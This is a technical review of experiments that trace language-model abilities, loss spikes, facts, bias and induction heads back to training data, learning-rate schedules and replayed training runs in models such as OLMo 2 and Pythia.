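The amount of extra text is unlikely to explain the rise in OLMo 2's score, because the last 186,000 steps of pretraining, or nearly 800 billion tokens, had raised it by only 1.6 points. The new data, the lower learning rate and the averaging of three midtraining runs to produce the final model could each explain the rise. In tests of six mixtures, Walsh and colleagues found that averaging raised multiple-choice scores by 0.3 to 2.0 points over the best single run.

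To separate data from learning rate, researchers could train four branches from the last pretraining checkpoint, with the same number of tokens and no averaging:

| | Old mixture | New mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate held constant** | A | B |
| **Learning rate lowered to zero** | C | D |

If the letters stand for How2Bench scores, C − A is the effect of lowering the learning rate on the old data, and B − A is the effect of the new data at a constant rate. D − C − B + A is the effect of making both changes minus the sum of their separate effects.

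Walsh and colleagues ran versions of C and D for other tests. Both started from OLMo 2 7B after 4 trillion tokens and trained for 50 billion more. The new mixture below is experimental and contains filtered web pages, mathematics and instruction data.

| Test | Before | Old mixture, rate lowered | New mixture, rate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 69.6 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Written answers | 63.2 | 64.5 | 70.2 |
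| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| School mathematics, 200 questions | 28.5 | 27.0 | 46.5 |

(The paper's text gives the first MMLU gain as 20 points, but the scores show that it is 2.0.)

On the multiple-choice tests, training on the old mixture with a falling learning rate produced 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained. On written answers, it produced only 1.3 of the 7.0 points, and on mathematics it didn't help. Whether the falling rate or the new data better explains a gain therefore depends on the ability tested. How2Bench requires written answers, which suggests that the new data caused most of the rise in its scores, but this is a guess until someone tests a model from branch C on it.

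Without such a comparison, researchers can easily credit the wrong cause. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, attributes a sharp drop in loss during the final stage to a larger share of high-quality text, but the learning rate was falling to zero over the same steps. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares learning-rate schedules and shows a similarly rapid drop in loss as soon as the rate begins to fall. MiniLingua's training loss is also hard to compare before and after the change in data because the new text may be easier to predict.

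### The same text at different learning rates

Even a full set of four branches might not separate the effect of the learning-rate schedule from that of the data mixture. The Index developers compared cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules, each with and without more curated text in the last 10% of training. Adding curated text gave the best score with the warmup-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered the score with the cosine schedule. They suspect that the cosine schedule leaves the learning rate too low at the end for the model to adapt to the new text.

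*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this kind of interaction in more than 250 runs. In one set, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. For example, if mathematics makes up 10% of this second stage, it can fill every batch for the last 10% of the steps, or half of each batch for the last 20% of the steps.

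The amount of each kind of text was the same in every case. Spreading the mathematics out gave a lower final loss on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout the second stage, but putting it all at the end worked best when the rate stayed constant. The lowest losses came from keeping the rate high for most of the period with mathematics and lowering it only near the end.

The schedule also affects how well a finished model fits the batches it read at different times. *Straight to Zero* (2025) compares final models' losses on their own training batches, in the order the models read them. Models trained at a constant rate fitted the last batches especially well. When the rate fell linearly to zero, the best-fitted batches came slightly before the end. Later batches therefore have an advantage even at a constant rate, and lowering the rate to zero removes some of it. This comparison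 helps separate the effect of a batch's position from that of the learning rate, which Lesci and colleagues couldn't do with their Pythia runs.

Weight decay helps to explain this, because it also shrinks whatever earlier batches contributed to the weights. If α is the learning rate and λ the weight-decay setting, the direct contribution of an update at step s shrinks by step T to a fraction

(1 − α_{s+1}λ) · (1 − α_{s+2}λ) · … · (1 − α_Tλ)

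In AdamW, weight decay multiplies what remains of each earlier update by 1 − αλ at every step, where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With α = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1 throughout, 37% of an update remains after about 33,000 steps. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) plots the final model's loss on each training batch against the step at which the batch was used. It reports that runs with different learning rates, weight decay or batch sizes produce curves of the same shape when the timescale of this shrinking matches.

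The Index developers trained two branches from one checkpoint for 50,000 steps to measure the effect of data with the learning rate held equal. The branches differed only in that one had 7% instruction data. That branch scored 51.2 on MMLU, compared with 43.8 for the other, but did worse on a test of everyday situations. Both branches improved sharply from the checkpoint. The comparison shows what the instruction data added, but it doesn't show why both improved, because both also had more curated text and a falling learning rate.

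Benchmark scores can also jump while the learning rate and data mixture stay constant. In one such period, between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, the MMLU score of the 1.9-billion-weight Index model rose from about 26% to 33%, and its developers can't explain why. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions instead of acquiring new knowledge. Repeating this part of training with different batches would show whether the particular text mattered.

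### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, often after a jump in gradient size. Because the spike begins within a few steps, researchers can look up the few batches that may have caused it.

Walsh and colleagues did this for an earlier OLMo model whose training had many spikes. The batches at the spikes often contained long runs of the same short sequence of tokens, repeated over and over. But this text didn't always cause trouble:

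- A sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data.
- It could cause a spike in one data order but not after a reshuffle.
- It could also appear in other batches of the same run without a spike.

The researchers then compared runs with and without this repetitive text counting toward the loss. Excluding it from the loss eliminated many of the gradient spikes, but not all. This is good evidence that repetitive text contributes to spikes, but it doesn't show that any particular batch caused a particular spike. For OLMo 2, they removed documents in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times in a row.

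Changing how the model's starting weights were drawn also reduced spikes. In a test run deliberately made unstable, mainly by shortening the warm-up, this change lowered the spike score for gradients from 0.40 to 0.03. The score is the percentage of measurements at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. Repetitive text therefore causes more spikes in some models than in others.

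According to Google's 2022 report on PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, the loss spiked about 20 times during training. Each time, the developers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and the spike didn't return. To test whether the batches alone caused the spikes, they started from a different, earlier checkpoint and trained on the batches around a spike. No spike occurred. They concluded that a spike requires both particular batches and a particular state of the model.

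Adam's update rule suggests one way this can happen. Suppose a weight's gradients have been close to zero for thousands of steps, and one batch then produces a large gradient G. With the default settings, m becomes 0.1G and v becomes 0.001G², so the weight moves by

α · 0.1G / √(0.001G²) ≈ 3.2α

Because m fades over many steps, the weight keeps moving even if every later gradient is zero, and the total movement comes to about 32α. If the weight's gradients had usually been about as large as G, v would already be near G², and the same batch would move the weight by only about α in total. The difference in optimizer state makes the batch's effect about 30 times larger in the first case. This is a simplified example, not an account of what happened in PaLM or OLMo.

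If a loss spike requires both a particular batch and a particular model state, we can't meaningfully attribute a percentage of it to the batch. The same may be true of a structure's onset, so a test run from one checkpoint measures a batch's effect only for a model in that state.

The two 410M PolyPythias runs whose loss spiked are natural cases for a broader test. Van der Wal and colleagues found that these runs' weight statistics diverged from those of the other seeds long before accuracy fell. The model may therefore have already been in an unusual state when it trained on the batches just before a spike. Training on those batches starting from several earlier checkpoints, and from a stable seed's checkpoint at the same step, would show how much that state mattered.

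## Retraining part of a run on altered batches

To test whether certain batches caused PaLM's loss spikes, Google's developers trained on those batches from a different checkpoint. In *Rewriting History*, Rahul Nadkarni and colleagues apply a similar idea to facts. They start from a checkpoint saved just before a model learned a fact, replace the documents that seem responsible, and retrain to see whether the model still learns the fact.

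### The procedure

The main experiments use ParaRel, a collection of facts with a sentence template for each relation, such as "The capital city of [X] is [Y]". The model ranks a list of possible objects by probability, and its answer is correct if the right object comes first. Nadkarni and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B and 7B on about 9,000 facts from 12 relations. They proceeded as follows:

1. They made checkpoints that were close together. They retrained the 1B model from scratch for 10,000 steps on the recorded batches, saving it every 500 steps. For the 7B model, they resumed training from the published checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 and saved it again 150 steps later.
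2. They chose facts that the model had just learned. It had to get the fact wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at the chosen one, and right from then on until step 10,000 (for 1B) or 30,000 (for 7B).
3. They searched the batches just before the chosen checkpoint for documents containing both the subject and the object, and kept only facts with matches.
4. They replaced each matching document with an unrelated one from the next stretch of training data. Over 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the original, which left the packing of the surrounding text unchanged.
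5. They loaded the earlier checkpoint with its optimizer state and trained on the altered batches, following the original learning-rate schedule.
6. They also trained from the same checkpoint on the unaltered batches, as a control.

Each replay lasted 500 steps (about a billion tokens) for the 1B model and 150 steps (about 630 million tokens) for the 7B model. The researchers ran each version five times. They estimated the effect of the documents by subtracting the average accuracy after the control runs from the average after the altered replays.

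Repeating the runs averages out the rounding differences but not the effects of the particular substitute documents, because all five runs of a version used the same altered batches.

### Removing and moving documents about a fact

The researchers tried two kinds of removal. One replaced only documents that named both the subject and the object, such as "France" and "Paris", and the other replaced every document that named either one. The table shows how much of the text each changed.

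| Model and steps | Facts tested | Naming both: documents | Naming both: tokens | Naming either: documents | Naming either: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500 to 2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1B, 2,500 to 3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7B, 2,000 to 2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 4.7% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7B, 3,000 to 3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

(For the 1B model, the second kind of removal used five fewer facts in each case.)

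Replacing the documents that named both lowered accuracy in all four cases, but accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common object for the relation. If the model had learned these facts entirely from the replaced documents, its accuracy should have fallen to about the baseline.

At the starting checkpoint, the model got all of these facts wrong, because only facts it got wrong were chosen. After a few hundred more steps of training without any of the matching documents, it got at least 30% of them right.

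Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several reasons. The model may have read about the same pair in earlier batches, put the fact together from several documents, or learned from text about similar entities. Some of the facts may also have been so close to the top rank that a few hundred steps on almost any text would have moved them there.

The search is also imprecise. It finds exact strings, so a document that uses another name for the subject stays in. In the other direction, plenty of documents mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital. The researchers had GPT-5 judge samples of the matched documents from all their experiments on factual knowledge. Depending on the test and the search method, it judged that 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question. (Its agreement with a human judge was only moderate.)

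A further experiment tested whether the specific pair of names mattered. The researchers substituted documents that expressed the same relation without naming the pair, such as text about other capitals, rather than unrelated documents. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models seem to have needed to train on text about the particular fact, not just the relation in general.

Replacing every document that named either the subject or the object stopped the learning completely. This result is harder to interpret because the replacement changed between 28% and 53% of the tokens. The researchers ranked the possible answers by raw probability, so a model that has recently read "Paris" much less often may rank it lower even if it has learned the fact.

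Accuracy on the remaining facts hardly changed, which is evidence against general damage to the model. However, this control group included almost all of the roughly 9,000 facts, most of which were presumably not about to switch from wrong to right and so would be less sensitive to any change in the text. A stricter test would randomly split the newly learned facts in half, replace the documents for only one half, and compare the halves after the same replay.

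The researchers also tried to make facts form earlier. For facts that the model had learned by the following checkpoint, they moved documents naming both the subject and the object into the earlier stretch, replacing 1.3% to 9.9% of the documents there. Accuracy on these facts rose in all four cases, to well above the baseline but never to 100%. When the model learns a fact therefore depends at least partly on when it sees text about that fact. By contrast, the transitions in PolyPythias' weights occurred at much the same steps after a complete reshuffle of the training data.

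### Questions without two names to search for

Many questions can't be reduced to a subject and an object, so for three multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods instead. BM25 scores a document by how many of the question's words it contains, with more weight on rare words. Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) turns the question and the document into vectors and compares them. Each query included the correct answer, and they replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question.

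The table gives the average accuracy over three runs on questions the model had just learned. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

| Test and model | Questions | Unchanged batches | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 160 | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU, 7B | 77 | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 47 | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
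| OpenBookQA, 7B | 50 | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ, 1B | 424 | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ, 7B | 353 | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

(OpenBookQA and SciQ consist of school-level science questions.)

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the baseline, as it did for ParaRel. Replacing the BM25 matches had the larger effect throughout. GPT-5 rated more of them as relevant, which may be one reason. But they also contained 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens as the DPR matches, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds more influential text per token.

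Moving BM25 matches from the next stretch of training to earlier in the run raised accuracy on questions the model hadn't yet learned by 8 to 27 points in the 1B model and 20 to 48 points in the 7B model.

### Why the same batches can give different dates

The table includes only questions that the model answered correctly at the chosen checkpoint in the original run. When the model trained again on the same batches from the same starting checkpoint, it answered only 78% to 90% of them correctly.

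The opposite happened with questions that the model first answered correctly at the next checkpoint. By definition, it got none of these right at the earlier checkpoint in the original run, but after an unchanged replay to the same step, it got 12% to 21% right.

The date when a model learns a fact depends partly on chance. In a made-up example, the margin is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, so the model is correct when the margin is positive. Suppose rounding differences make the margin vary between otherwise identical replays, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

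| Average margin | Share of replays with a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.1 | 16% |

If there are equally many facts of each kind, the model will get half of them right in a single run. If a researcher selects those facts and repeats the run without changing the training, the model will get only 65% of them right. Requiring the model to keep getting a fact right at later checkpoints excludes many lucky guesses. But the model can still guess right shortly before it learns a fact, and then keep getting it right because it has since learned the fact properly.

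Researchers need to compare an altered replay with control runs, not with the original checkpoint. For the 1B model on MMLU, accuracy after replacing the DPR matches was 14 points lower than in the original run, but only 3.8 points lower than in the control runs. Most of the 14-point drop came from how the researchers selected the questions.

### Hardware noise

Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences between identical replays to splitting the training across several graphics processors. A processor rounds the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it kept three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 after each addition. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

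Processors split long sums into parts and calculate the parts at the same time. The total then depends on the order in which the processor adds the parts, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains. A single processor will usually give the same result each time, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different generations of processor may split the same sum differently. Replaying an old run on newer hardware can therefore introduce differences that wouldn't occur between two replays on the same machines.

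These errors are tiny, but training can amplify them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from the training of small image-recognition networks, so that two copies would normally remain identical. They changed one copy slightly and continued training both on the same data. Changing even a single weight at the start of training produced a clearly different network by the end.

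They measured the difference mainly with the loss barrier. If θ and θ′ are the two final sets of weights and L is the loss, the barrier is

B = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of a mixture of the two networks, and the other terms are the loss one would expect by interpolating between them. If the mixtures work about as well as the originals, B is close to zero. A high barrier means that training has led the copies to separate solutions, with worse networks in between.

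The same small change had much less effect when the researchers made it 0.5% of the way through training. Lengthening the learning-rate warm-up from 2% to 20% of training also made the networks less sensitive, while using Adam made them more sensitive. No combination of settings the researchers tried removed the sensitivity at the start of training.

Kwok and colleagues didn't pretrain any language models, so the figure of 0.5% may not apply to them. If language models have a similar sensitive period, it could affect the replays in *Rewriting History*, which all take place in the first 0.4% of OLMo 2's training. Later replays won't necessarily be less noisy, because when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERTs and OLMo, the later checkpoints were sometimes more sensitive than the earlier ones.

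Over a whole run, the differences become large. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the full pretraining of a 1B model with identical starting weights and data order (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*). The new models agreed in behaviour with the original and with each other only slightly more than models trained from different seeds do.

The experiments on image networks also suggest a limit to what unchanged control runs can show. Replacing even an irrelevant document changes the weights slightly, and training may amplify that change as it amplifies rounding errors. Software that makes every calculation repeatable wouldn't solve this, because the altered replay would still diverge from the control. It would help to add a control run that replaces the same number of tokens in documents unrelated to the tested facts. If accuracy on those facts falls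 by as much as it did in the real experiment, the content of the removed documents can't be the explanation.

### How many control runs are enough

One control run shows that replays vary, but not by how much. If accuracy has a standard deviation of s between replays, and researchers run n altered replays and n controls, the standard error of the estimated effect is

s · √(2/n)

In the multiple-choice experiments on newly learned questions, s ranged from 0.6 to 6.5 points. With a typical value of 3 and three runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between versions is about 2.4 points. The 3.8-point drop on MMLU could be chance, but the drops of 25 points or more on SciQ are too large for that. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 18 runs of each version.

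Measuring the log probability of the right answer, instead of counting correct answers, would probably make small effects easier to detect.

### Replacing pronouns late in Pythia's training

Biderman and colleagues retrained the last part of several Pythia runs to study gender bias. For the deduplicated models at 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, they loaded the weights and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then trained each model to the end on the recorded data, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This covered the last 7% of training, from about step 133,000. For the 1.4B model, they also retrained the last 21%, from about step 113,000.

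The researchers measured bias with two tests. WinoBias contains sentences about people in different occupations, and they counted how often the model gave a higher probability to the pronoun that fits the job's stereotype. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and they counted how often the model predicted the more stereotyped sentence better.

Retraining on the altered text made every model less stereotyped on WinoBias, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, but the scores fluctuated during training. Biderman and colleagues weren't sure whether the fluctuations came from the models or the test. Performance on LAMBADA, a general test of predicting the last word of a passage, barely changed.

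This comparison isolates the effect of the pronouns much better than comparing two separate datasets would, since those would differ in many other ways. But Biderman and colleagues compare the altered models with the originals and don't report control replays. The reversal in the 6.9B model is probably too large to be noise, but a small change in a test that already fluctuates could be noise.

Both altered stretches also fall within the deduplicated models' second pass through the data, so the models had already trained on every altered document with its original pronouns. The experiment therefore shows that altered text can reduce a bias late in training, but not whether the bias would have formed if the earlier text had been different.

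Nadkarni and colleagues made a narrower change early in OLMo 2's training. They swapped pronouns only in documents that mentioned occupations for which the model showed a bias, making them feminine for stereotypically male jobs and masculine for stereotypically female ones. This changed less than 1% of the tokens. The bias fell in both model sizes and for both groups of jobs, with three runs of each version. However, the number of sentence pairs was small, from 18 to 91.

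### Ten experiments in one run

Each alteration tested by replay requires its own runs, but Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, made the changes for ten experiments in a single run. They trained OLMo 2 1B from scratch for 100,000 steps, or 210 billion tokens, with the original starting weights. They altered 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the text, and left the recorded batches otherwise unchanged. The inserted text included invented facts, mathematics problems and the answers to benchmark questions.

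For comparison, they took the published OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for 10,000 more steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, as in their own run. The two models ended up almost equally good. Loss on held-out text was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them. Accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions that weren't part of the experiments was 55.15% with them and 55.51% without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

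Some small insertions had a large effect. The mathematics problems made up 0.09% of the training tokens. Accuracy on new problems that took one step to solve was 99.6%, compared with 39.2% in the model without the insertions. On five-step problems, it was 51.5%, compared with 5.8%. On eleven-step problems, which were longer than any of the inserted ones, the gain was small, from 4.6% to 7.2%.

In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk removed text from the entire run. They chose 1,000 passages that the published model could complete word for word and replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy. The new model could still complete about 74% of them. Many were software licences and other standard texts, which exist in slightly different versions. An exact search can therefore miss much of the text from which a model learned something, even if it covers all of the training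 data.

### Testing whether the experiments interfere

Combining experiments in one run only works if they don't affect each other's results. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i when the run includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if Yᵢ(S) has the same distribution whether experiment i is alone in the run or combined with any of the others.

Checking every combination would require over a thousand full training runs, so they used short replays as an approximation. They started from the published checkpoint at step 100,000 and trained for 100 steps, with about 1% of the text replaced by data from a single experiment j. They then measured the results of all the experiments. The effect of j on i is

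Yᵢ({j}) − Yᵢ(∅)

where ∅ means that the text contained no experiments. Doing this for every j gives a table. The diagonal shows each experiment's effect on its own result, and the other entries show interference. A final replay included the data for all the experiments together.

To check that the method can detect interference, they first applied it to ten standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. The experiments in their own run showed no sign of affecting each other. The results were similar at a much later checkpoint and in the 7B and 13B models.

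To estimate how much the results vary by chance, the researchers trained for 2,000 steps without alterations and measured everything every 100 steps. They counted a difference as significant if it was larger than the full range of these measurements. This check is sensible, but it measures how much results drift along one run. Results could vary more or less between repeated replays from the same checkpoint, and measuring that variation would require several control runs.

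The test also can't detect interference that takes more than 100 steps to develop. It doesn't work for the experiment that removed memorized passages either, because the published checkpoint had already been trained on those passages many times. Leaving them out for another 100 steps would have made no significant difference.

### Earlier text and lasting effects

Removing text from a short replay doesn't remove what the model learned before the starting checkpoint, which is already in its weights and optimizer state. If a fact appears in 50 documents before the checkpoint and in one after it, removing the last document may have little effect, even if the model learned the fact only from such documents. A small effect therefore doesn't show that this kind of text is unimportant.

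One could investigate this by replaying training from several progressively earlier checkpoints, removing the matching documents from each checkpoint onwards. If removing 500 steps' worth lowered accuracy by 20 points and removing 2,000 steps' worth lowered it by 60, the earlier documents would account for much of the accuracy that remained after the shorter removal. The longer replays would take more compute and give rounding errors more time to grow, so they might also need more repeats. Replays aimed at an attention head have the same limitation if the head has been developing for thousands of steps.

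Short replays also measure effects soon after the model has read the text. In the 7B experiments, the model had read the average document only about 75 steps before the final measurement. At the rate of forgetting that Chang, Park and colleagues measured for invented facts, a gain measured 75 steps after exposure would shrink by a further 50% of its peak size by 7,500 steps after exposure. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar pattern for whole batches. The loss on a new batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then gradually rose to the level of a model that had never trained on that batch.

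For the same reason, a replay in which the model hasn't learned a fact by step 2,000 may only have delayed the learning. The model could learn the fact from another document at step 2,300 and end up no different from the original. To find out, researchers would have to continue training both the altered replays and the controls on the same later batches and see whether their accuracy converges.

The substitute documents in *Rewriting History* would complicate this, because they come from the next stretch of training. A model that continued on the recorded batches would train on them twice. Bordt and Pawelczyk avoided this problem for some of their replacements by taking them from a part of the corpus that their run would never reach. Their run used only the first 210 billion of the roughly 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's corpus.

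## Which training examples speed up induction heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) estimated how much each training sequence helped to form a particular induction head, then retrained Pythia models with the highest-scoring sequences left out or repeated. Researchers can find documents that taught a model a fact by searching for the names in that fact, but a text search doesn't work for induction heads because nearly every document contains some repetition.

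### From a gradient to a score

The score is an influence function, which estimates how a measurement would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has brought the weights to a point where the average loss is as low as it can get nearby. Someone then adds the loss on example z once more, multiplied by a small number ε. This pulls the weights away from the minimum, but the further they move, the harder the rest of the data pulls them back. How fast that resistance grows depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, gives for every direction. The two pulls balance when

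H · Δθ + ε · ∇L(z) = 0

where Δθ is the change in the weights and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. Solving for Δθ gives −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z). Multiplying this by the gradient of the measurement f and dividing by ε gives the score:

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

If the score is positive, giving z more weight should raise f.

Chen and colleagues calculate all three parts using only the weights of the head they are studying. For an induction head, they compute the probe function f on random blocks of tokens that repeat. At each position, f measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, so it covers copying as well as attention. When the researchers used a probe for attention alone, the sequences it picked out had a weaker effect on the head. For previous-token heads, f is the average attention to the preceding token.

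An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but a score restricted to the induction head leaves out a sequence's indirect effect through that earlier head. Such effects could be substantial. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, even though those layers were untrained. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path but expected the result to be too noisy, so they scored previous-token heads separately.

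The derivation also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which can't be true 1,000 steps into a run of 143,000. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that classical influence functions are unreliable at intermediate checkpoints for this reason. The scores are best treated as predictions to test by retraining.

### Approximating the curvature

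In Pythia-14M, the query and key matrices of a single head have 8,192 weights in total. Their Hessian, which has to be inverted, has 8,192² entries, or about 67 million. Chen and colleagues avoid inverting it directly by using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

EK-FAC starts from the fact that the gradient of a weight is the product of the input x that the weight receives and the gradient g at its output. The average squared gradient can stand in for the curvature. If the sizes of x and g are unrelated, then

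average of x²g² ≈ (average of x²) · (average of g²)

The same idea applies to whole matrices. A 128 × 128 matrix describes the inputs and a 64 × 64 matrix describes the output gradients, for a total of 20,480 numbers. Inverting these two small matrices is enough to invert the approximate Hessian.

In practice, x and g are often related. Suppose x² is 7 and g² is 3 on half the tokens, and both are 1 on the other half. The averages are 4 and 2, so the approximation gives a curvature of 8, but the true average of x²g² is 11. EK-FAC keeps the directions from the two small matrices, then measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients, which would give 11 in this example.

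Taking curvature into account can change which example ranks higher. The next example has just two directions.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Score without curvature | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probe | 2 | 1 | | |
| Curvature | 4 | 0.5 | | |
| Loss gradient, example X | −4 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Loss gradient, example Y | 0 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

If we ignore curvature, X scores −(2 × −4) = 8 and Y scores 2. But the loss curves steeply in direction 1, so the rest of the data keeps the parameters from moving far that way. Dividing by the curvature lowers X's score to 2 and raises Y's to 4.

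Chen and colleagues score the query and key matrices as one block, because the effect of changing one depends on the other. They score the value and output matrices separately and add the three scores, which ignores any interaction between the blocks.

### Masking and repeating the top tenth

The researchers trained Pythia models of four sizes from scratch with the official settings and data order, saving checkpoints more often than in the published runs. For each size, they chose a strong induction head and scored every sequence in a window of training that included when the head formed. In one set of runs, they masked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, so the model learned nothing from them. In another, they inserted extra copies of those sequences.

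| Model | Steps scored | Sequences scored | Masked | Repeated | Copies inserted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000 to 1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Step 900 |
| 31M | 0 to 1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | Step 800 |
| 70M | 0 to 999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | Step 700 |
| 160M | 0 to 799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 | Step 600 |

(The paper gives 10% as the most it changed, but the copies for the 160M model come to 12% of the sequences scored.)

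Masking the chosen sequences delayed or weakened the induction head at every size, and repeating them made it form earlier. Masking or repeating the same number of random sequences made almost no difference. The same held for previous-token heads.

A stricter comparison used sequences that matched the high-scoring ones in source, entropy, and the number of repeated token pairs and triples. Repeating the high-scoring sequences still had the larger effect, so the score reflects something besides the amount of repetition, though it isn't clear what.

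Chen and colleagues also checked that the heads helped predict the right token, as well as attending to the right place. They gave Pythia-14M sequences in which a random pattern A B C appeared once, followed later by A B, and measured how much disabling the head lowered the logit of C. The masked, repeated and unchanged runs ranked in the same order on this measure as on the attention score.

In the 14M model, the other attention heads mostly changed in the same direction as the chosen one. In the 160M model, some became stronger and others much weaker, with one head's score falling by 0.26. A single head's score is therefore a less reliable guide to the whole model at larger sizes.

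As in the smeared-key experiment, models that read the same text in the same order formed their heads at different steps. The 160M model's head had largely formed by step 800, while the 14M model's rose mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000. (This also suggests that size affects the date more, at least among very small models, than the formula from Aoyama and colleagues implies. But these are dates for one chosen head, and they mark the end of its rise instead of the beginning.)

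### XML, LaTeX and strings of nonsense

Many of the highest-scoring sequences look like text that a developer might want to filter out. One is an XML settings file for a computer terminal's colours. Each colour is a long string of encoded characters, and the strings are identical for long stretches. Other sequences contain LaTeX, PHP code, database rows or the letters "Aczg" over and over.

This makes sense because induction heads copy repeated text. Grammar and meaning also help a model predict the next word in an ordinary sentence, but copying is almost the only way to predict the second copy of an encoded colour, so the gradient should favour it strongly. Some of this text may also risk causing loss spikes. The filter that OLMo 2's developers used against them might catch the "Aczg" string but not the XML file.

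Sequences that scored highly for one induction head in Pythia-14M also tended to score highly for the others. Their scores for other kinds of heads were about a tenth as large. The method therefore seems to find text that suits induction in general rather than one particular head.

Chen and colleagues also scored training sequences for induction heads in OLMo 2 1B and 7B. The highest-scoring sequences include alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and a list of misspelled searches for magnesium hydroxide tablets. They suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. They didn't retrain either model, so nobody knows whether masking these sequences would make the heads form later. Scoring took 80 processor-hours for the 1B model and 384 for the 7B. Retraining the 1B model to test this should be feasible, since Nadkarni and colleagues have already retrained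 it for 10,000 steps to study facts.

### Text written to speed up the heads

To test whether structure matters more than content, the researchers made artificial text with the same patterns as the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences from Pythia-14M. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the sequences' structure without their subject matter, which produced about 900 distinct patterns. DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a program for each pattern to generate new examples.

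The table shows the induction score at the end of each model's window.

| Model | Synthetic sequences | Score without them | Score with them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

These gains of about 10% to 16% measure the heads' progress at a certain step, not their final strength. Patterns from the 14M model worked at every model size. In the 160M model, they did better than that model's own patterns, which raised the score by only 2.6%. The figures don't include a measure of variation between runs, so it's hard to say whether that difference is real.

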